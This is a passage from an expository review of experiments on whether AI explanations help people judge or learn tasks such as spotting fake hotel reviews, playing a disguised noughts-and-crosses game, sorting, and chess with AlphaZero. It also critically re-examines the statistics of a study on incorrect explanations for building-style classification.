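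Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, at 86% with the article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with the explanations. But people with the explanations accepted 86.5% of all answers, compared with 71.5% for the article and 64.7% for the paragraphs. These averages imply that people accepted about 60% of the wrong answers with the explanations, 26% with the article and 19% with the paragraphs. The group with the paragraphs also wrongly rejected about one right answer in six. Part of the explanations' influence may have come from the instructions, which told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer.

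The search program matched words without assessing whether the answer was correct. It only pointed to parts of the article, which people could then compare with the answer. This worked less well for answers that summarised several points, where people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanations and seemed somewhat more accurate than people with the paragraphs. People who check much longer outputs may face the same difficulty. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

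*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes features that make an answer easier to verify from features that make it seem more authoritative or complete. Similarly, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes judging explanations by whether they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. An explanation that makes every answer more convincing would score badly on this measure, even if people liked it.

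By that standard, a rough explanation beside a single answer can still be useful if it leads people to evidence that they understand and can check with less effort than the task itself. Fok and Weld suggest that a path drawn only 90% of the way to a maze's exit might still save enough work to help. Even a visible error can help people notice that an answer is wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the assistant wrongly stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time with these explanations and 83% of the time with the consistent ones, though the questions also differed, so the contradictions may not account for the whole gap.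 Removing the population figures would have made the Brazil explanation read better, but would probably have led more people to believe the wrong answer.

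## Fake hotel reviews, with the same explanations used before and during the task

Highlighted words rarely let a reader check an AI's answer, but people might still learn from them. Lai and colleagues tested highlights for both purposes in experiments on fake hotel reviews. Some participants studied highlighted examples in a tutorial and then judged new reviews alone, some saw highlights only on the reviews they were judging, and some had both. Few other experiments have used the same kind of explanation both before and during a task.

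The reviews came from a dataset by Myle Ott and colleagues. It contains 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 fakes written by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The researchers used 80% of the reviews to develop two models and kept the other 320 for testing. The simpler model, a linear classifier, was right on 86.3% of the test reviews. BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018, was right on 90.9%. To explain an answer from either model, software highlighted the ten words that most influenced that answer.

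### Highlights without a lesson

The tutorials built on an earlier experiment with the same reviews. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, gave people three practice reviews and then asked them to judge 20 more. Each group got different help from a linear classifier that was 87% accurate.

| Help beside each review | Human accuracy |
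|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Model's answer | 61.9% |
| Model's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Model's answer and highlights | 72.5% |
| Model's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlights without the model's answer helped only slightly, and even that gain may have come from the practice reviews. One of these was a fake in which the software had highlighted "my" many times. A participant treated those highlights as a lesson and reported looking for the same pattern afterwards.

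Highlights beside the model's answer helped more, but partly because they made people more likely to follow the model. Participants agreed with it 78.7% of the time when they saw the real highlights and 73.4% when the software highlighted words at random. Even random highlights, or a false statement that the model was only 50% accurate, produced significantly more agreement than the answer alone. With a model this accurate, more agreement alone would raise people's scores. Lai and Tan suggested teaching people what the highlights meant before asking them to use them.

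Lai and colleagues argue that some tasks need this teaching more than others. A model that recognises objects in photographs emulates people, who can easily tell whether its reasons are sensible. But a model that detects fake reviews may find patterns people don't know about, because the right answer depends on whether the writer stayed at the hotel, not on what readers think.

### How the researchers made the tutorials

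One tutorial was a list of six guidelines paraphrased from scientific papers on fake reviews. According to the guidelines, fake reviews contain more superlatives and more mentions of things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, while genuine reviews contain more concrete and spatial detail. Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on the list.

Other tutorials used ten reviews from the training data. Participants judged each review, then saw the correct answer, the model's answer and the highlights, which marked words associated with fake reviews in red and words associated with genuine ones in green. Ten reviews can show only a small part of what a model has learned, so the researchers compared three ways of choosing them.

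The simplest was to choose at random. Another, an existing method called SP-LIME, looks for reviews that together cover as many important words as possible. Let W<sub>ij</sub> be the importance of word j in review i, ignoring whether it points to "fake" or "genuine", and let it be zero if the software did not highlight the word. The overall importance of the word is

I<sub>j</sub> = √(Σ<sub>i</sub> W<sub>ij</sub>).

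The method then looks for a set S of at most ten reviews that maximises

coverage(S) = Σ<sub>j</sub> c<sub>j</sub>(S) × I<sub>j</sub>,

where c<sub>j</sub>(S) is 1 if any review in S has word j highlighted and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the method must pick two of three reviews. Review A has highlights on "Chicago" (importance 2) and "my" (1), review B only on "Chicago" (2), and review C only on "bathroom" (1). The overall importance of "Chicago" is √(2 + 2) = 2, and that of each other word is 1. A and B together have a coverage of 3, as do B and C, while A and C have a coverage of 4. The method picks A and C because a second example of "Chicago" would add nothing. With many reviews, trying every set would take too long, so the algorithm adds one review at a time, choosing the one that increases coverage most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

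Research on learning suggests that people remember things better if they see them repeatedly, with gaps in between. Lai and colleagues therefore designed a third method of choosing examples, which counts a word only if it appears in two chosen examples at least three places apart, such as the first and the fourth. A final tutorial showed the guidelines before and after ten examples chosen by this spaced-repetition method.

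None of these methods checks whether a pattern holds outside the dataset. SP-LIME and spaced repetition both favour words that strongly affect the model's predictions, so if the model relies on a quirk of the data, the tutorial will probably teach it. Lai and colleagues hoped participants would recognise such patterns and correct for them.

### What people could do after a tutorial

In the first experiment, 480 people in six equal groups each judged 20 new reviews with no help on the screen. Lai's doctoral thesis, *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (2022), gives the exact results.

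| Tutorial | Accuracy afterwards | Participants who found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | – |
| Guidelines | 60.4% | 80.0% |
| Random examples | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| SP-LIME examples | 57.8% | 72.5% |
| Spaced-repetition examples | 57.9% | 65.0% |
| Guidelines and spaced-repetition examples | 59.2% | 90.0% |

Only the guidelines and the random examples significantly improved accuracy over no tutorial, by about six percentage points, or roughly one more correct answer in 20. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the tutorials, so there is no evidence that choosing the examples carefully helped. The random examples received the lowest usefulness rating but led to the highest accuracy, so participants' opinions were a poor guide to what they had learned.

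Interviews with 16 engineering graduate students before the main experiments suggest why people learned so little. The students worked through early versions of the tutorials and then judged reviews while thinking aloud. Seven of the 12 who saw examples relied on memorised words or simple pattern-matching. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were confused about why the software had highlighted particular words, and they made up reasons to help them remember. Like many of MYCIN's rules, the highlights linked evidence to a conclusion without explaining the connection.

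Some people came up with good theories. One student who had not seen the guidelines judged a review fake because it contained nothing specific, which is close to one of the guidelines. Another judged reviews by length, reasoning that nobody would take the time to write more than five lines. All eight students who saw the guidelines remembered and used a couple of them, but four said there were too many to remember.

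A student who learns to look for specific details could do so for hotels anywhere, but one who has memorised "Chicago" might do badly elsewhere. The test scores could not distinguish these two kinds of learning, because the test reviews covered the same 20 hotels as the training reviews and the fakes came from the same group of writers.

### Highlights after a tutorial

Lai and colleagues suspected that people could not remember enough from a short tutorial, so in the second experiment they added help during the task. All 480 new participants took the tutorial that combined guidelines with spaced repetition, then judged 20 reviews each.

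| Help beside each review, after the tutorial | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
| Highlights in a single colour | 57.8% |
| Red and green highlights | 70.7% |
| Red and green highlights, model's answer | 72.3% |
| The same, with guidelines | 70.5% |
| The same, with guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy | 74.0% |

Red and green highlights improved accuracy by about ten points, and adding the model's answer made no significant difference. Lai and colleagues find this encouraging, because people could do well without seeing the model's answer. But the colours reveal much of that answer. In the review that praises Chicago for a wonderful stay, seven of the ten highlighted words are red and three are green. A participant could answer "fake" by counting the colours, without knowing anything about fake reviews.

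The results with single-colour highlights support this reading. These highlights marked the same words but did not show whether each one suggested a fake or a genuine review, and participants did no better with them than with no help. Participants had just studied ten examples highlighted in red and green. If they had learned which words suggest a fake, the single-colour highlights should have helped them find those words.

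Of the 320 people who saw red and green highlights, 26 scored higher than the model on the 20 reviews they each judged, compared with 2 of the 480 people in the first experiment. With so few reviews each, some of them probably succeeded by luck, and every group's average was at least 12 points below the model's. Participants who saw the model's answers followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones. The tutorial may have helped, but everyone in this experiment received it, so there is no way to tell.

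### Simple and deep models

The third experiment included people who had taken no tutorial. It also compared highlights from the linear classifier with two kinds from BERT. One kind used LIME, a method that approximates BERT's behaviour around a single review with a simple set of word weights, so the highlights could be red or green. The other used attention, a measure of how heavily BERT draws on each word in its internal calculations. Attention does not show which answer a word favours, so these highlights had a single colour. The tutorials used spaced repetition, with examples and highlights from the same model and method that participants would see during the task. All 480 participants saw highlights while judging reviews, but not the model's answer. Lai and colleagues presented these results:

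| Source of the highlights | No tutorial | After a tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 64.1% | 72.8% |
| BERT with LIME | 59.2% | 64.9% |
| BERT with attention | 54.1% | 58.2% |

BERT was more accurate than the linear classifier, but its highlights were significantly less useful, so the best model for making decisions may not be the best one for teaching people. One likely reason BERT's highlights helped less is that the linear classifier gives a word the same weight in every review, so what people learn about "my" from one example also applies to the next. In BERT, a word's influence depends on the words around it, so a lesson from one review may not apply to another. LIME's highlights also only approximate what BERT does.

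When people saw the linear classifier's highlights, the tutorial raised their accuracy by 8.7 points. In the first experiment, the same kind of tutorial raised accuracy without highlights by only 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different groups of people. Still, people seem to have learned more from the tutorial about using the highlights than about judging reviews by themselves.

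The tutorial may explain this. The model happened to be right about all ten selected examples, which came from its training data, where it made fewer mistakes than on new reviews. Participants saw the correct answer after each example, so they could see that the model had been right every time. They could have learned to trust the colours without learning anything about fake reviews. This would have improved their scores, because the model was right about six times in seven, but it would not have helped them notice its mistakes.

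These two features also limit what the experiments can show about imperfect explanations. Because participants always saw the correct answer, a bad reason from the model could have misled them during the lesson, but a wrong answer could not. And because the tutorial contained no model errors, the experiments did not test lessons drawn from such errors. Participants never saw, for example, a genuine review covered in red highlights with a note that the model had misjudged it. Lai and colleagues thought their tutorials had failed to establish the right level of trust, and recommended that future ones show a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

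They also recommended letting people change words in a review and watch how the model responds. In his dissertation, *Empowering Humans with Machines* (2024), Liu describes testing this idea with Lai and Tan on two other tasks: predicting whether defendants would break the law or their release terms, and identifying people's professions from short biographies. Interactive explanations did not improve accuracy, although participants predicting defendants' behaviour were more likely to call the AI's help useful. They were also more likely to fixate on characteristics such as age and race, so exploring the model may have reinforced their existing biases. Liu later designed tutorials that use selected concepts and examples to teach fine distinctions between images, but he tested them on simulated learners, so it is unclear how much people would learn from them.

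### How much useful information the explanations contained

When an explanation brings little improvement, it may have contained little useful information, or people may have failed to use what was there. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to tell these apart. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the available information relates to the correct answer and always makes the best choice. Three of this decision-maker's scores are useful here:

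- R<sub>∅</sub> is the accuracy with no information about the individual review, which is 50% when half the reviews are fake.
- R<sub>Z</sub> is the accuracy with only the explanation.
- R<sub>X</sub> is the accuracy with the full text of the review.

R<sub>X</sub> − R<sub>∅</sub> is the most that anyone could gain from the review, and R<sub>Z</sub> − R<sub>∅</sub> is the part available from the explanation alone. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who has seen the review and the model's answer gains nothing from an explanation, because the software computes the explanation from both. An explanation can therefore help only people who miss something in the review or use it badly.

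To estimate what people miss, Guo and colleagues give the ideal decision-maker people's own judgments, A, and then add the explanation, Z. The gain, R<sub>A,Z</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>, is the useful information that the explanation adds to what people already know. If people's judgments allow an accuracy of 55%, for example, and adding the highlights raises it to 70%, the gain is 15 points. If people already notice everything the highlights reveal, the gain is zero, however accurate the highlights are. The behavioural value separately measures how much real people's accuracy changes when they see the explanation.

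Guo and colleagues applied these measures to the 2018 hotel-review experiment, in which people saw explanations during the task, not to the later tutorials. The highlights and the similar reviews each contained about 40% to 50% of the information available from the text, and supplied 26% to 39% of what people's own judgments had missed. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments on beer and book reviews, nearly all the explanations added almost nothing to what people already knew. This difference makes sense, because most people can tell whether a review is positive but few can tell whether it is fake.

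The behavioural values followed the same pattern. When shown beside the model's answer, highlights raised accuracy on hotel reviews by 10 points and similar reviews raised it by 8. In the beer and book experiments, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and 1 points. But random highlights also raised accuracy on hotel reviews by 7 points, and the uncertainty ranges for real and random highlights overlapped, so much of the benefit may have come from participants trusting an accurate model more. The estimates of information are also approximate, because the dataset did not include the explanations participants saw and Guo and colleagues had to recreate them.

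They use their framework to dispute Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation must help people verify an answer. They argue that an explanation can also be useful by helping people get more out of information they already have. The hotel-review results give this some support, since highlights improved accuracy even though nobody could use them to verify that a review was fake. However, Fok and Weld's claim was about complementary performance, and no group in the hotel-review experiments came within 12 points of the linear classifier's accuracy.

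Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what those people lack. The same approach could improve tutorials. SP-LIME prioritizes words that are important to the model, even if learners already know what those words suggest, and a ten-example tutorial has little room for such words.

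## Learning strategies from machines, from simple games to chess

In the hotel-review experiments, people judged reviews slightly better after a tutorial of randomly chosen examples with highlights. They might have learned just as much from the same examples and correct answers without the highlights, so this result doesn't show what the highlights contributed. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, proposed a stricter standard in 1988.

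Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, summarise Michie's three grades of learning program. A weak one gets better at a task as it receives more data. A strong one also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read, such as if-then rules. An ultra-strong one measurably improves the people who study its results. Later researchers turned this highest grade into a subtraction:

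effect of an explanation = C<sub>ex</sub> − C.

C<sub>ex</sub> is the average post-test score of people who studied examples with the machine's explanation, and C is the average score of people who studied only the examples. Both groups take the test unassisted, on new cases. The explanation helped if C<sub>ex</sub> − C is positive and did harm if it is negative. An explanation can fail to raise scores even if it is faithful to the program, true of the task and popular with its readers.

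### Noughts and crosses in disguise

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to noughts and crosses. The first three trials, with university students, German middle-school pupils and online workers, showed no consistent effect. The adults knew the game too well to improve much, and the pupils seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information, so the researchers disguised the game.

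In the Island Game, two players take turns claiming nine territories, three on each of three islands. Each territory is marked with symbols for one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The three islands replace three of the eight winning lines in noughts and crosses, and shared resources replace the other five. The best strategy is the same in both games, but the winning lines are much harder to see in the Island Game.

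A program called MIPlain learned how the first player can win. At the start, it could already make legal moves, recognise a win and count pairs. A pair is two of a player's marks on a winning line whose third place is empty. MIPlain's rules were correct, but the effects of explanations based on them depended on how far away the win was.

| Moves needed to win | MIPlain's rule | Later play, compared with learning alone |
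|---|---|---|
| One | Make a move that wins. | No clear difference |
| Two | Make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. | Better |
| Three | Make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you can use the two-move rule. | Worse |

Participants first learned the game and the idea of a pair, then chose moves in 15 positions, five of each kind. In nine practice positions, they picked one of two moves and found out which was right. One group got only this feedback, while the other also saw words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules, that explained the right move and the wrong one. Everyone then chose moves without help in rotated or mirrored versions of the first 15 positions, so the test shows little about how people would handle unfamiliar ones.

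The researchers analysed 58 of the 90 online participants, those whose first scores were close to average, with 29 in each group. On two-move positions, the group with explanations finished ahead (p = 0.028; chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 3% of the time). On three-move positions, the groups started level, but the group with explanations got worse (p = 0.005). A further trial with students left only nine people to analyse, too few to confirm either result.

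Some participants also described their strategies in writing. Among online participants who had seen explanations, 2 of 37 answers about two-move positions stated the rule clearly and completely, compared with 1 of 33 among those who had not. Nobody did so for three-move positions, and online participants rarely mentioned more than one of that rule's conditions. Ai and colleagues think learning only part of the rule harmed people. This is plausible, because someone who remembers only that a good move makes one pair will often choose a bad move.

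### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues proposed a "cognitive window" to explain these results. It limits how long a rule can be and how much effort it can take to apply. Michie had earlier described a "human window", a range of programs that people can understand because they don't require too much memory or calculation.

The limit on length treats a learner as someone searching through every rule that they could build from the parts available. Suppose a rule has n clauses, each clause follows one of m templates and contains at most j conditions, and there are p basic ideas to put in them. The number of possible rules is then

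m<sup>n</sup> × p<sup>(1 + j)n</sup>.

For MIPlain's rules, m is 4, j is 2 and p is 2 (making a move and counting pairs), so each clause multiplies the possibilities by 32. The two-move rule has two clauses, which gives 1,024 possibilities. The three-move rule contains the two-move rule, so it has seven clauses and about 34 billion possibilities. The researchers estimated from the written answers that online participants could manage two clauses and students four. They conjecture that an explanation that exceeds a group's limit does harm.

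The limit on effort applies to the number of symbols a person must hold in mind while applying a rule. A board counts as ten symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself. Imagining a move takes 34 symbols: 12 for the question of where to move, 21 for the old and new boards together, and 1 for the result. An explanation should help only if applying its rule takes less effort than working out the move from the rules of the game alone.

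An ordinary game of noughts and crosses illustrates the two-move rule. Crosses hold the top-left and bottom-right corners, noughts hold the centre and the top-right corner, and it is crosses' turn. A cross in the bottom-left corner makes pairs down the left side and along the bottom, and it blocks noughts' diagonal. To confirm that this wins, a player who knows the rule imagines one move (34), counts the crosses' pairs (13) and counts the noughts' pairs (13), for a total of 60. A player who doesn't know about pairs must imagine the same move, all four replies and a winning answer to each, which makes nine moves and a total of at least 306.

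The two-move rule is therefore short enough to learn and saves effort, so it should help, and it did. The one-move rule saves no effort, because people would look for a winning move anyway. The three-move rule would save effort if a person remembered all of it, but it is too long. The theory fits the results well, but the researchers estimated its limit on rule length from the same experiment. Three-move positions are also harder in other ways, so the rule's length may not fully explain the harm.

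### Teaching the parts first

If a rule is too long to learn at once, a teacher can begin with one of its parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with merge sort, a standard computer method for putting items in order. Merging combines two ordered rows by repeatedly taking the smaller of their first items, and merge sort repeats this step. Given 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, it makes the ordered pairs (4, 6), (2, 5) and (1, 3), merges the first two pairs into (2, 4, 5, 6), and then merges the result with (1, 3).

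Participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two fruits at a time. Some practised merging before sorting, and others practised sorting first. Within each order, half saw explanations of merging that were based on a program's rules. Nobody received an explanation of sorting, and everyone took the sorting test last. The researchers analysed the 79 of 124 participants who scored close to average on a reasoning test, in three groups of 20 and one of 19.

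People who learned merging first sorted more accurately (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). Part of this advantage may have come from having practised sorting more recently. The explanations made no significant difference to scores in either task. For merging, Ai and colleagues had predicted this, since the program's rules were already the simplest solution and could not save anyone effort. But with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

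The researchers also compared the order in which people weighed the fruits with 24 sorting methods. Of the 20 people who learned merging first without explanations, 2 weighed the fruits in an order resembling merge sort at least once during practice, and 9 did so in the test. The share of attempts that resembled merge sort also rose, from 2.5% to 10%, so the increase wasn't only due to the test having eight sorting problems and the practice four. This suggests that a few people worked out something like the method for themselves.

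People who learned merging first, with explanations, moved towards quick sort, another efficient method, which divides the items into those lighter and those heavier than a chosen item. The number who used something like quick sort rose from 7 to 13 of 20, and these attempts were more accurate than the group's other attempts. The explanations may therefore have changed how people sorted without raising their average score.

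### Lessons written by language models

In these experiments, researchers had to write templates that turned a program's rules into explanations, and an expert has to do this again for every new subject. A language model can write explanations of almost anything on request. Ai and colleagues tested whether such explanations could teach people to find a fault with as few tests as possible.

The best strategy is to choose the test that divides the possible faults most evenly. If a circuit has eight parts that might be faulty, a test that splits them into two groups of four gives one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no result can give. A test that separates one part from the other seven gives only 0.54 bits on average. The same strategy works for finding a blockage in water pipes or a number in an ordered list, so the researchers taught it with circuits and tested it on all three.

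One program learned the strategy as a set of logical rules. Two language models trained on computer code described the rules in English, and a third model combined their descriptions into explanations. Three models then rated the explanations. The researchers read the highest-rated ones and chose ones that were technically correct, rejecting some that did not account for the structure of the circuit.

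Of the 144 people analysed, 40 learned from practice and feedback alone, 62 also saw the models' explanations, and 42 saw short explanations by experts. On 15 test problems, each person's score depended on how much information their chosen test would yield. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41).

Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, the experts' explanations led to better results on circuits than the models' explanations or practice alone. The models' explanations were no better than practice alone. These results need confirmation because the analysis was exploratory and the researchers examined several subgroups. They suggest that the experts' text helped because it was brief and kept to the main rule, while the models' text was long.

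The judge models had rated the longer explanations higher. They also rated newly generated explanations of the Island Game above the researchers' templates, even though the templates had helped people with two-move positions. The explanations came from models released in early 2025. Newer models may teach better, but a high rating from another model would be poor evidence of this.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

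The strategies in these experiments were new to the learners but familiar to experts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead tried to teach four of the world's best chess players ideas from AlphaZero that humans may never have had. AlphaZero is a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations.

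The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position, the search produced a best line of play and several worse ones. The network represents every position as a long list of numbers, z, and the researchers looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step t.

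The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The plus sign marks the best line and the minus sign a worse one, so the weights represent something that the best line always has at least as much of as the worse one. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Of the weights that fit, the method chose those with the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero. The researchers call the result a concept.

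Many of these concepts were useless outside one position, so the researchers applied two filters. For the first, they took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and kept the concept only if this training helped more than training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter kept only concepts that could be reproduced more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games, and removed 27.1% of the remainder. About 17 in every 1,000 concepts passed both filters.

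Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no name or description of any concept, so the lesson consisted entirely of worked examples.

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
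| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with creating weaknesses in the opponent's position. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it to the same square in two steps, because the first step provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn. The pawn's advance exposed the enemy king, which later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The grandmaster called the idea "clever", and went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

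*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also describes a failure. The concept was to gain space even when that means losing material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but in a later puzzle rejected AlphaZero's move because of a reply that AlphaZero rated as weak.

Overall, correct answers rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant. Their standard error of 0.12 looks too small, since scores that rose on some concepts and fell on others imply at least 0.3, but the gain would still be hard to explain by luck alone. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, which makes it less likely that scores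 rose because the second test was easier.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. No grandmaster took both tests without the lesson, or studied AlphaZero's play on unrelated concepts in between, although the researchers had made the second comparison for the early version of AlphaZero. The grandmasters may have learned to look for surprising moves, which would have helped with any of these puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players of this strength already look for such moves. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

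It therefore does not meet Michie's standard, which requires a comparison with people who learn by themselves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters predicted AlphaZero, not whether they won more games. Schut and colleagues noticed that after the lesson, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another, so the scores may understate what the players learned.

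### True lessons and winning moves

The Island Game shows that a true lesson can still do harm, so designers need to find out what learners do after a lesson as well as check beforehand that it is true. The circuit explanations passed an expert check, but people learned nothing measurable from them.

The truth of a lesson is easier to check in games. A computer can play out every continuation of the Island Game and confirm MIPlain's rules. Nobody can do this for chess, but AlphaZero's wins are good evidence that its moves are sound, even when a grandmaster finds them unnatural. A player who learned a false lesson about strategy would tend to lose games, but a doctor who learned a false rule from MYCIN might treat many patients before noticing the error.

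AlphaZero's wins are stronger evidence that its moves are good than that an explanation of them is correct. The weights that define a concept may not capture why AlphaZero chose a plan, and Schut and colleagues note that a single plan may combine several concepts. Even if the explanation is wrong, a grandmaster who studied the examples would still be studying strong moves. An unfaithful explanation therefore does less harm to a lesson from examples than to a lesson in the machine's reasons.

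None of these experiments asked people to catch a machine's mistakes. AlphaZero probably makes some, since earlier research that Schut and colleagues cite suggests that small changes to a position can mislead it. A grandmaster who has learned that AlphaZero's strangest moves are often its best might be slower to object when it blunders.

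## What people learn from right answers with wrong reasons

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves got no reasons with them, so false reasons couldn't mislead them. Language models usually give reasons, and they can give a false reason for a right answer, as when the fake hotel review was correctly flagged but the reason given was that it described the bathroom. To find out whether people learn such false reasons, researchers have to keep the answers right, vary the reasons, and then test people without the AI.

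### Learning architectural styles from an AI

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with photographs of buildings. They asked 160 people in the United States to classify each building as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone first read short descriptions of the styles. Art Nouveau buildings have curving, asymmetrical lines inspired by nature. Art Deco buildings have angular, upward-pointing lines and strong contrasts of colour. Georgian buildings are symmetrical and made of brick, stone or wood.

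Participants classified six photographs alone, then 12 in the main task, then six new ones alone. In the main task, one group of 40 had no help from an AI. The other three groups of 40 saw answers from GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, and these answers were always right. One group saw only the answers, one saw the answers with correct explanations, and one saw them with incorrect explanations.

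*Don’t be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the paper, shows two explanations for why a building is Georgian. In paraphrase, they read:

- **Correct:** The front is symmetrical, with evenly spaced sash windows and a central doorway framed by classical columns. The stone and the balanced proportions are also typical of the style.
- **Incorrect:** The building has strong vertical lines and emphasises geometric forms. The symmetrical windows and simple brickwork add to the effect.

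Strong vertical lines suggest Art Deco, so a person who believed the incorrect explanation might look for the wrong features in Georgian buildings. But symmetry and brick are Georgian features, according to the descriptions participants read. The researchers had asked GPT-4o to mislead people using things visible in the picture, and in this example some of those things were good evidence for the right answer. The experiment may therefore have tested explanations that were partly wrong.

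The table shows each group's average scores. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

| Help in the main task | Before, alone | Main task | Afterwards, alone | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 |
| Answers only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 13.7 |
| Answers and correct explanations | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 13.7 |
| Answers and incorrect explanations | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 11.2 |

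People who saw incorrect explanations still seem to have learned something. They gained 14 points more than the group with no AI, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061).

### Testing the "misinformation effect"

Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless describe a "misinformation effect", a term from research on how false information distorts people's memories of events. They had predicted that people who saw incorrect explanations would be less able to classify buildings on their own and to explain the architectural styles.

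The post-test gives little support for the prediction about classifying buildings. The group given incorrect explanations scored 9.2 points lower than the group given correct ones (p = 0.043). Correcting for multiple comparisons raised the p-value to 0.085, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The researchers seem to have corrected for only two comparisons when they made three, and correcting for all three would give about 0.13. The tests were also one-sided, meaning they could detect only a difference in the predicted direction, which makes such a difference easier to find.

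The preprint called the result significant and claimed support for the prediction. The journal version says that the data do not support the prediction, although its abstract still reports damage to "procedural knowledge", the researchers' term for being able to do the task. Other work has repeated the stronger claim. Baer and colleagues, for example, cite the experiment as evidence that incorrect explanations make people perform worse when they later work alone.

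The scores from before the main task weaken the claim further. The group with correct explanations started 6.7 points ahead of the group with incorrect ones, so most of the later gap existed before anyone saw an explanation. Out of 240 answers per test, the group with correct explanations got 33 more right than before and the other group got 27 more, a difference of only 2.5 points (p = 0.97). Still, the experiment was too small to show that incorrect explanations are harmless. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in gains runs from 17 points worse with incorrect explanations to 12 points better.

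Correct explanations did not increase the gain over answers alone either, which suggests that people learned mainly from the answers. A correctly labeled photograph is an example of a style, and participants could also reopen the written descriptions during the main task. The group without AI had no labels to learn from and did not improve.

Spitzer and colleagues also argue that incorrect explanations made people retain less, because scores fell sharply once the AI's help was gone. Scores fell by 22.7 points for people who had seen incorrect explanations, 22.5 for those who had seen only answers, and 20.0 for those who had seen correct explanations. These falls are poor evidence of lost knowledge, because main-task scores were high due to the right answer being on the screen. Removing it would lower scores even if nobody forgot anything.

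Two of the differences that the researchers attribute to incorrect explanations remain significant after correction. One is in the main task, where people given incorrect explanations scored lower than people given correct ones (p = 0.021). Because the AI was always right, these scores measure how often people chose its answer. People rejected 14% of its answers when the explanations were incorrect and 7.5% when they were correct. The group that saw only answers rejected 12%, which was not significantly different from the group with incorrect explanations. The group with correct explanations also had a head start, which may account for some of its advantage.

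The other difference is in how well people could explain the styles. After the post-test, participants described each style in their own words. A language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 5, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. Converted to percentages, the averages were:

- 57.2% with no AI
- 62.4% with answers only
- 60.0% with correct explanations
- 54.6% with incorrect explanations

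People who saw incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people who saw only answers (p = 0.046), but not significantly worse than people who saw correct explanations (p = 0.104) or had no AI (p = 0.241), so the evidence is thin. The scores may also partly measure memory, because the language model scored people's answers by comparing them with descriptions they had read at the start.

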